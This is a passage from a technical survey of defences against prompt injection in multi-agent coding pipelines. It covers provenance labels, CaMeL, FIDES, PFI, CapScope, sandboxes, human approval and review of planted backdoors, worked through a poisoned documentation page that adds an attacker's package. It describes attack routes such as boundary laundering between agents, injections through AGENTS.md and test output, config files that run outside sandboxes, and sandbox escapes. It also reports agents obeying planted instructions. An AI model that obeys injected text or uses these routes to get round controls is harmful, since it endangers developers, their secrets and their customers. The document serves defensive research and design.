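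## Labels that follow web text into the coding agent

Fixed fields and short hints both limit what the browser agent can tell the coding agent. Another group of defences lets the full text cross handoff 2 but attaches a provenance label, which records where the data came from and what the system may do with it. Ordinary software checks the label at handoff 3, before the coding agent's action takes effect. In the payments pipeline, this check would let a sentence from the documentation page become a comment in the shop's code but prevent the page's text from determining which packages the shop installs.

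The check uses the origin of the data, which most permission systems ignore, and it does not have to recognise an attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email. An injected instruction can still email sensitive data out, because the sandbox restricts actions without checking where the data came from.

### How a label spreads

The rules for labels come from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that dates from the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adapts them to agents.

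When a tool returns data, software labels either the whole result or each field. The simplest label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The developer's request is trusted and a public web page is not. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive of their labels, which Costa and colleagues write as T ⊔ U = U. An install command that joins the developer's choice of library to a version number from a web page is therefore untrusted as a whole.

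A label can also list people. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If the labels listed possible authors instead, the summary's label would name all four people, since any of them might have written part of the summary.

Language models make label tracking less precise. Software cannot determine which words in the context window influenced a model's output, so it gives the output the combined label of everything in the window, even if most of it was irrelevant.

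Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a rule for that tool. A rule for consequential actions, such as payments, can require that the decision to act and all the details come from trusted material. A rule for sending data can require that every recipient has permission to read it. A rule can also treat the parts of one action differently. For a messaging tool, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted recipient but accepting a message that draws on a web search. Similarly, a rule could allow web text in comments but not in commands.

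### CaMeL: a program written before the page is read

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in March 2025. It addresses a weakness in the dual-model pattern, whose privileged model can still act on a value taken from untrusted text. Willison (2025) explains the team's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and mentions that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes replaces the address. The privileged model has only a variable name for the address, so it sends the document to the attacker.

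CaMeL's privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python before the system reads anything untrusted. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which values each result came from. Bob's address came from the notes, so it inherits their label. The rule for sending email requires a trusted recipient, so the interpreter prompts the user to approve an untrusted address.

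The fixed program guarantees control-flow integrity, meaning that text on a page can influence which of the program's existing branches runs but cannot add a step. This guarantee alone does not protect the payments library. A reasonable program would read the documentation, list the packages the documentation requires and install each one. The list would include the attacker's package, and only a rule about where package names come from would stop the program from installing it as planned.

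*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark at comparable task performance. Later tests suggest that it reduces performance more than this. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that CaMeL completed half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks once they switched on its rules about data. They also found gaps in CaMeL's label tracking that could let secret information leak. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters.

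### FIDES: labels without a fixed program

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model decide what to do as it goes. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the model's context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also read the variable's contents, but from then on its whole context is untrusted and the rules block most consequential actions.

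The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with labels and rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On average, FIDES completed about 50% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the agent with no rules. A stronger reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, recovered some of the loss and raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. But after correcting cases that the benchmark had misjudged, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against the ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules off and none with them on.

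That zero depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a real developer has no list of attacks to work from. The formal guarantee also covers only direct flows of data, so an observer might still learn a little from the order in which the agent calls its tools.

### Prompt Flow Integrity and the installation guide

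*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) starts from a case very similar to the payments library one. A user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. The agent finds an attacker's guide, and its steps install malware. The guide doesn't need to include instructions addressed to an AI system, because the user has already told the agent to follow it.

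The PFI system divides the work between a trusted agent with full permissions and an untrusted agent with few. The trusted agent receives a numbered placeholder in place of each piece of web text. Software stores the text with a record of its source and, where available, details such as its owner. When the untrusted agent answers a question, the answer inherits the records of everything that agent read.

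PFI alerts the user when untrusted data is about to enter a privileged action, or when the trusted agent is about to read untrusted text as instructions, as it must to follow an installation guide. The alert shows the text, its source and its intended use, which makes it much more informative than the Antigravity prompt that described a data leak as a "visual debug token".

Kim and colleagues tested PFI on AgentDojo and on 19 file-handling tasks for a command-line agent. The file-handling tasks are the closest to coding of any used to evaluate these three designs. The completion rates below are from the paper's main comparison.

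| Measure | AgentDojo | Command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, ordinary agent | 81% | 89% |
| Tasks completed, PFI | 62% | 68% |
| Alerts per task, PFI | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Extra time, PFI | 63% | 215% |

No attack succeeded against PFI with any of the four models tested. This protection is partly automatic, because the placeholders keep injected text away from the trusted agent unless the user releases it. But Kim and colleagues also counted an attack as failed whenever PFI warned the user, because the user might then refuse. In those cases protection would depend on the user's answer, and Claude Code's users approved nearly all the requests they saw.

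The loss in completed tasks may shrink with models newer than the four tested, which all date from 2024. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that the ordinary agent completed and PFI failed. About three quarters of these failures happened because the trusted model misused placeholders or wrote poor questions for the untrusted agent.

### The payments library under a labelling rule

Suppose the shop's developer adopts a rule that text from the web may appear in a comment but not in a shell command or a dependency's name. The coding agent works from the developer's request, which is trusted, and the browser agent's report, which inherits the web page's label.

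| What the coding agent tries to do | Source of the text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the payments library | Developer's request | Allowed |
| Add the attacker's extra package | Web page | Blocked |
| Explain the currency units in a comment | Web page | Allowed |
| Add a second package that the library really needs | Web page | Blocked |
| Run a setup command from the installation notes | Web page | Blocked |

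The rule blocks the attack however the attacker words it, even with a false error message or a plausible reason for the extra package. It also blocks the attack when the browser agent paraphrases the text, because the software copies the label onto whatever the browser agent writes.

The fourth row shows the rule's drawback. The maintainers' genuine requirement and the attacker's false one are on the same page, so they have the same label and the rule blocks both. A more detailed label might not separate them. If it recorded the site's address, both would still be labeled as coming from the library's official documentation. If it listed possible authors, that would help only if the site kept track of who wrote each passage.

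The exception for comments is also risky because the next coding agent to open the file will read them, even though a compiler ignores them. An ordinary source file has no place for a provenance label. Unless the system stores the label elsewhere and restores it later, the attacker's sentence will reach that agent as part of the shop's own trusted code.

Most of what the coding agent writes is program code rather than comments or commands. The code has to call the library's functions, and the agent may know their names only from the documentation. The agent therefore cannot write the integration if the rule treats code like a command, but treating it like a comment lets a hijacked agent hide a harmful action in the code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a dangerous web request into the program instead of making the request itself.

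### Labels lost between agents

A label is useful at handoff 3 only if it survives handoff 2, and running CaMeL on every agent does not ensure that. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a team made up of an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each using GPT-5.2 and protected by CaMeL. The user wanted a summary of job applicants' details sent to a colleague on Slack. Someone had planted an instruction in the database to send the details to an outside address as well.

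The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their plans, but the orchestrator included the summary, with its planted instruction, in its written request to the notification agent. An agent in such a team treats the agent that calls it as its user, so the notification agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

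They also prove that this problem arises in any system that has more than one agent, at least one tool that returns untrusted data, and agents that can use one tool's result in a request to another tool or agent. In any such system, some user request will cause untrusted data to enter an agent's instructions, so the system as a whole lacks control-flow integrity even if every agent has it individually.

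In multi-CaMeL, each request between agents contains a written instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and variables, which keep their labels and which the planning model cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

Across five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% represents about nine successes in more than 4,700 attempts, all by boundary laundering. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that it might not resist stronger ones.

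On a separate set of 112 tasks involving industrial equipment, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. These tests used no rules about data, so a ban on web-derived package names could lower the completion rate further.

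Most of the failures happened because an agent had to write its program before seeing the data. In some tasks, the agent could tell that it needed another step only after a tool returned its result. Programming from unfamiliar documentation often has the same problem. Under multi-CaMeL, the orchestrator could attach the browser agent's report as a variable when telling the coding agent to add the payments library, but the coding agent's planning model would have to plan the work without reading the report.

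### When everything the agent writes is untrusted

If the coding agent reads the report instead, the documentation enters its context window, and everything the agent writes after that inherits the untrusted label. This is the main difficulty with labels. Even the name of the payments library is labeled untrusted when the agent copies it correctly from the developer's request, because the software cannot determine which source the model used. A strict rule would then block the one package the developer asked for, along with nearly every edit.

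Labels and rules can stop much of an agent's work. In the second row of the FIDES table, an ordinary agent with both completed only 20% of the Slack tasks, down from 93%. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules blocked as intended. A coding agent that follows installation notes is doing the same kind of task.

By contrast, labels interfere very little with the agent's work when it can ignore the untrusted text. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, tested a successor to FIDES called PRUDENTIA on replicas of Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab. PRUDENTIA stopped every attack without asking for human help. But the tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, which the agent could do without reading what strangers had written.

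The order of the work can help a little, because a label affects only what the agent does after reading the text. The coding agent could install the developer's chosen library first and open the documentation afterwards. PRUDENTIA encourages this planning by telling the model about the labels and rules. Before opening a variable, the model must explain why it needs the contents and list the tool calls it plans to make next.

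A designer could also have a quarantined model read the documentation and write the integration. The coding agent would save the result in the right file without reading it, so its context would stay trusted. But it would have trouble fixing mistakes, because if the new code failed a test, the error message would come from running untrusted code and would be labeled untrusted too.

FIDES partly solves this problem for short answers. Its labels can include a value's type as well as its source, so a rule can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted text. This works like the typed handoff, and the coding agent again loses explanations and examples.

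More precise tracking might reduce the problem. Costa and colleagues mention research that identifies which messages influenced a model's response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone, so that irrelevant material no longer affects the label. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes two newer systems with similar aims. NeuroTaint tracks influence through models and ordinary software, and Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources have influenced the sensitive details of a tool call. Precise tracking could remove the page's label from the library's name, but not from the integration code, because the documentation did influence that code.

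Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider letting a coding agent use only trusted documentation when it performs sensitive actions. They expect this to make the agent significantly less useful, and someone would still have to decide which sites to trust.

### Releasing a page by hand

All three designs let a person override a block. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that this burdens users, who have to write and maintain the rules and may start approving requests without thinking if they receive too many.

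To reduce the number of approvals, PRUDENTIA lets the user endorse a piece of data once, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. The user has to approve each action separately unless they endorse the email first, in which case that one approval covers all ten.

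On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about 19 human decisions across the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed 37. Their completion rates were similar, at 73% and 76%. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison with an undefended agent is unfair, because many real agents ask for approval before every consequential action. With o3-mini and no human help, an agent that needs such approval could complete only 24% of the tasks, compared with 50% for FIDES and 59% for PRUDENTIA.

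These results assume that people reject anything an attacker has caused, which is doubtful for the payments library. Before the coding agent reads the installation notes, PRUDENTIA could ask the developer to endorse them. The developer would see a normal guide that lists two packages and would have little reason to refuse. The agent would then trust the attacker's line and could install the extra package without asking again. When one endorsement replaces ten approvals, a mistaken endorsement allows all ten actions. Approving each action separately would at least have shown the developer the extra package's name.

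PFI has a similar weakness in its option to trust a source permanently. A developer who used that option for the library's documentation site would also trust anything an attacker later added to the site.

Agent systems can limit what a mistaken release can do. PRUDENTIA lets users endorse data as trustworthy but gives them no equally general way to declare secret data public, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the recipient and the situation. In LLMBDA, a programming language for agents, each release is a visible instruction that a reviewer can find and question. Garby and colleagues, who designed the language, also prove that releasing data from the untrusted label leaves the protection of secrets intact. In the payments pipeline, an endorsed page could still lead the agent to install the wrong package, but its text could not override the rules against sending out the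 shop's keys. Those rules would not cover a package that ran outside the label system.

Garby and colleagues had a computer check their proofs and built their agent's software from the same code. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. It completed about as many tasks as a version of CaMeL with its data rules switched off.

### Comparing the action with the request

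*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines labels with a check on what the user asked for. The system intervenes just before each tool call. It traces whether untrusted material could have influenced the call, then works out the call's effects and compares them with permissions drawn from the user's request. Text from a web page cannot extend those permissions.

The evaluation of PACE covered eight benchmarks and three families of models. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. Its task completion rate was at most three percentage points below that of an undefended agent. Most of the security came from comparing effects with the request, and tracing influence contributed less.

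For the payments library, this second check would test whether the developer's request covers the extra package. If the request names only the library, the check would block the extra package, but it would also block a second package that the library really needs. If the request says to install whatever the documentation requires, the attacker's package might pass.

Li and colleagues ran all their experiments on a looser version of PACE than the one with the formal guarantee. The looser version can restore a call that the influence check has blocked if the request appears to authorise it. The small loss in completed tasks was measured only on this version, so the loss under the stricter one is unknown.

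## Limits on what the coding agent may write, and checks before code runs

A developer can endorse a poisoned page by mistake, and a system can lose a provenance label when one agent passes text to another. The coding agent may then treat the attacker's line as a normal installation step. The damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do at handoff 3 and on who checks its work at handoff 4 before other programs run it.

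### CapScope: separate permissions for each agent

Many coding agents can act on any file or command they can name, within whatever sandbox they run in. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, which instead gives each agent its own short list of permissions. CapScope assumes that an agent may follow an injected instruction, and blocks the resulting action if that agent lacks permission for it. It does not try to recognise malicious text.

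CapScope sets the limits before any agent opens a file. A language model receives only the developer's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts what the job will require. Ordinary software checks the prediction and turns it into a ceiling on what any agent may do during the job. Each permission allows reading or writing particular files or folders, or executing particular commands, such as the one that runs the tests. The software stores these permissions outside the models' context windows, so nothing an agent reads later can raise the ceiling.

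When the orchestrator delegates work, it requests permissions for the new agent, and the software grants only those within the ceiling. If *D* is the ceiling and *C*′ is the set of requested permissions, the new agent receives

{*c*′ ∈ *C*′ : *c*′ ≼ *c* for some *c* ∈ *D*}

where *c*′ ≼ *c* means that *c*′ allows nothing that *c* does not. Permission to edit a whole source folder can therefore shrink to permission to edit one file, but never the other way round. The orchestrator may be unable to edit anything itself and still pass on a write permission that the ceiling includes.

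Bouras and colleagues describe an attacker who asks for a new signing key in the login code by planting a message in a project's test output. The agent that runs the tests reads the message and may try to obey it, but has no permission to write. A second agent can edit the source code but has not read the test output. A single policy for the whole job would have to allow the edit for every agent or for none.

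### How well CapScope worked

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. An orchestrator directed one agent that ran the tests, one that edited the code and one that checked the repair. The researchers planted an instruction in one of five places, such as a code comment or the test output. The instruction was to run a program or change a file that the repair did not involve. The table covers 75 runs for each setup, all with the model qwen3.5-flash.

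| Permissions | Attacks carried out | Bugs repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added limits | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the job, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference. It covered familiar dangers such as reading stored passwords, while the attacks asked for ordinary project work. An agent tried to carry out the planted instruction in 34 of the 75 runs, so a cautious model does not explain CapScope's low figure.

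All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, an agent instruction file that the orchestrator normally reads. Bouras and colleagues explain that an injection can influence how the orchestrator describes a subtask and which permissions it requests. The ceiling limits the damage, but an orchestrator that has read the attacker's text can still give the wrong agent a permission that the job needs.

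CapScope repaired four fewer bugs than the setup with no added limits. Two of its seven failures happened because the initial prediction left out a write permission the repair needed. In two others, the agent running the tests found the right fix, but it never reached the agent that could apply it. The remaining three repairs passed their tests but ran past the time limit. The average job took more than twice as long, partly because agents often repeated a request after CapScope had refused it. A person watching could have stopped these repeated requests, but the experiment allowed no human approval. Larger jobs would probably be missing permissions more often than these small repairs were.

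For the payments library, CapScope could stop the coding agent from changing the login code or running an unrelated program. The extra package is harder to block because the agent has to edit the project's dependency list, and a write permission covers the whole file, including any line the attacker wants to add. An execute permission would have to name the exact packages the agent may install, because general permission to run the install command would also cover the attacker's package.

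A designer could give both permissions to an agent that sees only the developer's request, and have a second agent write the integration from the browser agent's report. The second agent could then only ask for the extra package. Someone would still have to decide whether to grant a request that looks like a normal part of the job.

### Sandboxes, networks and branches

CapScope checks which command an agent runs, but not what the command does. A test runner, for example, executes the project's own code. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend also running agents in a sandbox, where the operating system restricts every program the agent starts.

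OpenAI's Codex uses a sandbox by default. On a developer's computer, it can write only to the project folder and temporary folders, and the commands it runs have no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. It asks before going beyond those limits. Its web search normally returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This reduces exposure to injections, but OpenAI advises treating the results as untrusted.

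The cloud version of Codex runs a job in two phases. The setup phase can use the network to install the packages the developer has specified. The system then removes any secrets, and the agent starts work, offline by default. The developer can therefore install the payments library before the agent reads anything. While offline, a hijacked agent could not download the extra package or send out the shop's code, but it could add the package to the dependency list so that the next setup or build downloads it. Secrets are available during setup, so a hostile package's installation script could read them then.

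Claude Code also has a sandbox, but it is off by default. It covers the shell commands that Claude runs, while the built-in tools for files and web pages follow separate permission rules. Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. A hijacked agent could send out the developer's login keys if the network were open, or alter other software on the computer to regain network access if files were unrestricted. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude Code can offer to rerun it outside the sandbox, unless the developer chooses a stricter setting.

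Network rules usually work by address, so they are a poor defence against the extra package. A developer who lets the agent contact npm to install the payments library also gives it access to everything else on npm. The rules do more to stop leaks, which is the main reason GitHub gives for putting its Copilot cloud agent behind a firewall.

GitHub also confines that agent to one branch, a separate line of changes that doesn't affect the main version of the code until somebody merges it. Developers can similarly give an agent its own copy of the repository and discard the copy if the result looks wrong. Discarding it doesn't undo anything a command did outside the copy while the agent was working, such as sending a key to another computer.

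Sandboxes can have flaws of their own. In July 2026, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel reported in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that they had crossed security boundaries in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity.

### Files that other programs obey

Some files in a project folder are settings for other programs. Git, the system most projects use to record changes, can run a program called a hook whenever a developer saves a new version. An editor's settings can name a program to start, and a package manager's settings can specify where to download packages from. An agent's own configuration determines which tools it loads the next time it starts.

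Those other programs often run outside the agent's sandbox, with all the developer's privileges. An agent that can write their settings can therefore make them do things it could not do itself. This is another confused deputy problem, except that the attacker's request is stored in a file until the more powerful program reads it. The developer may not open the editor or use Git until long after the agent finishes, so stopping the agent does not remove the danger.

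Coding tools protect some of these files even when the rest of the folder is writable. Codex makes the project's Git data and two folders of agent configuration read-only. Claude Code's list, published in Anthropic's documentation, is much longer and includes settings for Git, editors, shells, package managers, and build tools such as Gradle and Bazel. Depending on the mode, Claude Code asks the user about a change to one of these files or sends the decision to its classifier. A standing rule that lets the agent edit files does not pre-approve these changes.

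These lists cannot cover every file that controls another program, because their makers have to know about each one and new tools bring new configuration files. Some of the files also have to remain writable for the agent to do its job. Claude Code's list protects npm's settings but not the file that lists a JavaScript project's dependencies, which the agent has to edit to add the payments library. The attacker's line would go into that same file. A developer who cannot lock it can still use ordinary software to compare it with the previous version and report each new package separately.

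### Asking a person to approve each action

A developer who works with a coding agent decides whether to allow actions while the agent works and whether to accept the code at the end. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied these decisions separately, and that an action's effects may never appear in the code. For example, a careful code review would not reveal that the agent had copied a password somewhere while working.

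Beurer-Kellner and colleagues object to relying on human approval because constant approval requests defeat the purpose of automating the work, and people who are tired or annoyed stop reading them. They add that an attacker can make a harmful change look so ordinary that even an attentive person would approve it. In Forever Security's test of Cursor, approving the attacker's command took a single keypress.

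Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic measured how often people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. According to Anthropic, 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

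The testers rejected only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product. The testers also worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so developers might be more careful on their own computers. But the commands were easier to judge than most attacks would be. A request to install a second package along with the payments library isn't clearly dangerous, and the classifier might well allow it too.

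Uninformative approval requests are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of them, users had approved actions automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not which files the command would affect. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but the person approving it doesn't know what the script contains.

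People do seem to pay attention to other kinds of question. Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Some rejections are surely about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that users read the plans. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often and also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of judging each command.

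A designer could therefore ask the developer fewer, more informative questions. Before the payments job installs anything, the system could show the developer the two packages and note that the request named only one. The developer could respond in a few seconds and would see the one fact that distinguishes the attack from the legitimate work. A prompt to approve the agent's install command as written would take about as long to answer but give the developer much less information.

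### Reviewing the finished change

At handoff 4, a reviewer can examine everything the agent wrote before the project accepts it. GitHub requires a person to review and merge the Copilot cloud agent's work, and the person who requested the work cannot approve it. GitHub also scans the code for security flaws by default and checks each new dependency against a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities. The dependency check could identify a package that somebody had already reported, but it would not flag a new malicious package or the harmless one in the payments example.

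Human reviewers can miss attacks that look like ordinary maintenance. In 2024, an attacker added a backdoor to the compression tool XZ Utils after years of legitimate contributions to the project. The backdoor reached prerelease versions of major Linux distributions before an engineer found it by chance while investigating slow logins.

Many teams now have AI models review code as well. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three of these models find exploitable bugs planted by attackers. AI agents planted the bugs in 14 widely used open-source libraries, producing 1,088 working attacks. A reviewer succeeded only if the exploit no longer worked on the code after its review. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped 85% of the attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 88% and GPT-6-Sol 91%.

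Reviewers missed more attacks when they had more code to review. In the simplest kind of test, with a single change, they missed at most 2% of attacks. When they examined between 50 and 199 changes at once, they missed 17% to 24%. These tests also differed in other ways, so Yang and colleagues had Sonnet 5 review 143 of the same attacks with most of the unrelated changes removed. It then caught 90%, up from 80%.

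In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) found much lower detection rates. They tested six combinations of reviewing software and model, using a benchmark of 208 attacks on ten real projects. The reviewers caught 50% to 60% of the attacks when they examined one pull request (a proposed set of changes) at a time, but only 16% to 22% when they examined 24 together. Both studies suggest that reviewers do better with less to read, but they used different attacks and ways of scoring, so neither gives a rate that a shop's developer could rely on.

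In the payments pipeline, the agent could submit its change to the dependency list separately from the hundreds of lines of integration code, so that a reviewer sees only two new package names. An unneeded package is also easier to spot than a subtle bug, though the reviewer has to look outside the change to find out whether the library needs it.

A second reviewer helps, but less than expected from each model's individual score. Yang and colleagues found that a model from another company caught about two thirds of the attacks that a Claude reviewer missed. Of the 1,088 attacks, 28 got past all three models, whereas only about two would have if the models' misses had been unrelated.

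A team can also discard changes that a reviewer rejects instead of accepting the reviewer's repairs. In 79 of the 100 attacks that survived GPT-6-Sol's review, the model had edited the wrong part of the code, usually after rejecting the change. Discarding rejected changes would have prevented most of those failures, but the team would also lose some legitimate work whenever a reviewer rejected a harmless change.

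### Builds without secret keys

Reviewers usually read the shop's edited files but seldom read the code of every package those files bring in. The automated build runs both. If the build machine holds a key for publishing the shop's software, any of that code may be able to use the key.

Many projects also run their tests before anyone reviews a change, so that reviewers can see whether it works. For changes made by the Copilot cloud agent, GitHub by default requires someone with write access to the repository to review the code and approve the automated jobs before they run, although a team can turn this requirement off. This protection depends on the reviewer noticing a problem in the code, so it has the weaknesses described above.

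Keeping secrets out of the build protects them even if that person makes a mistake. The shop could test every new change on a temporary machine that has no publishing keys, customer data or access to the company's network. A hostile package could still waste computing time or falsify the test results, but it could steal only the code under test. After approval, a separate job that holds the publishing key could upload the finished software without running any of it.

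An agent's job must not be able to alter anything that a job with access to secrets will execute. Cline's issue-sorting agent had no publishing key, but it shared a cache with a job that did. The setup phase in Codex's cloud version calls for the same caution, because packages install while secrets are still present. A developer could leave publishing keys out of that environment, since adding a payments library does not require them.

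Removing keys from the build protects the shop's ability to publish, and so protects everyone who installs its packages. It does not make the finished software safe. If reviewers accept a hostile package and the shop releases software that includes it, the package will run on the live site, where customers enter their card details.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for deciding which of these limits an agent needs. It names three properties:

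- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta says that until prompt injection can be reliably detected and refused, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it takes in untrusted text, it can reach something valuable, and it can do something with what it reaches. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by requiring human approval. Meta's reasoning is that a serious attack usually depends on all three, so removing any one would usually stop it.

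One of Meta's examples is an agent that writes and runs code on a company's internal systems. It has properties B and C, so Meta would restrict its inputs by checking who wrote each piece of data before the agent reads it. Another example is a web research agent with properties A and C. It runs in a sandbox without the user's logins or private data.

These two examples closely resemble the browser agent and the coding agent in the payments pipeline. The browser agent reads public pages and can contact websites, but it cannot access the shop's systems. The coding agent can change the repository but never opens a web page. Each appears to have only two of the properties, and each has its own context window. Meta describes a new session as one with a fresh context window, so a designer might conclude that splitting the work satisfies the rule.

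If the browser agent sends its findings as free-form text, the coding agent processes untrustworthy input just as if it had opened the page. A stranger's instruction can pass through the report, as it did in the Cornell Tech experiments. The report also brings back some of the old text that a fresh context window removes. The table applies the rule to several versions of the pipeline.

| Version | Untrustworthy input | Sensitive access | Changes or outside contact |
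|---|---|---|---|
| Browser agent alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coding agent with a free-form report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agent with a few typed fields | Only the values | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agent with a free-form report, offline in a copy with no secrets | Yes | Only the copied code | Only within the copy |

The third version restricts A, so the coding agent can no longer receive a stranger's sentence, although a field can still contain a false value. The fourth restricts B and C while the agent works, but lets it read the full explanation of how the library handles currencies and retries. The shop would have to accept that the agent may see its code, which is less risky when the agent cannot send that code out.

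The coding agent's requests to the browser agent can also carry private data, as in the Antigravity demonstration, and the browser agent then has all three properties. The typed fields in the third version don't prevent this, so the designer also needs to restrict those requests. In the fourth version, the browser agent should finish its research before the coding agent starts, and the coding agent should have no way to send it requests.

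The fourth version only postpones the decision to handoff 4. The shop eventually wants the new code on its live site, and deploying it will let the work of an agent that has read a stranger's text change a sensitive system. Meta's Rule of Two permits this if a person approves it, but Meta warns that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. A pipeline can therefore satisfy the rule and still depend on one reviewer asking why a payments library needs a second package.
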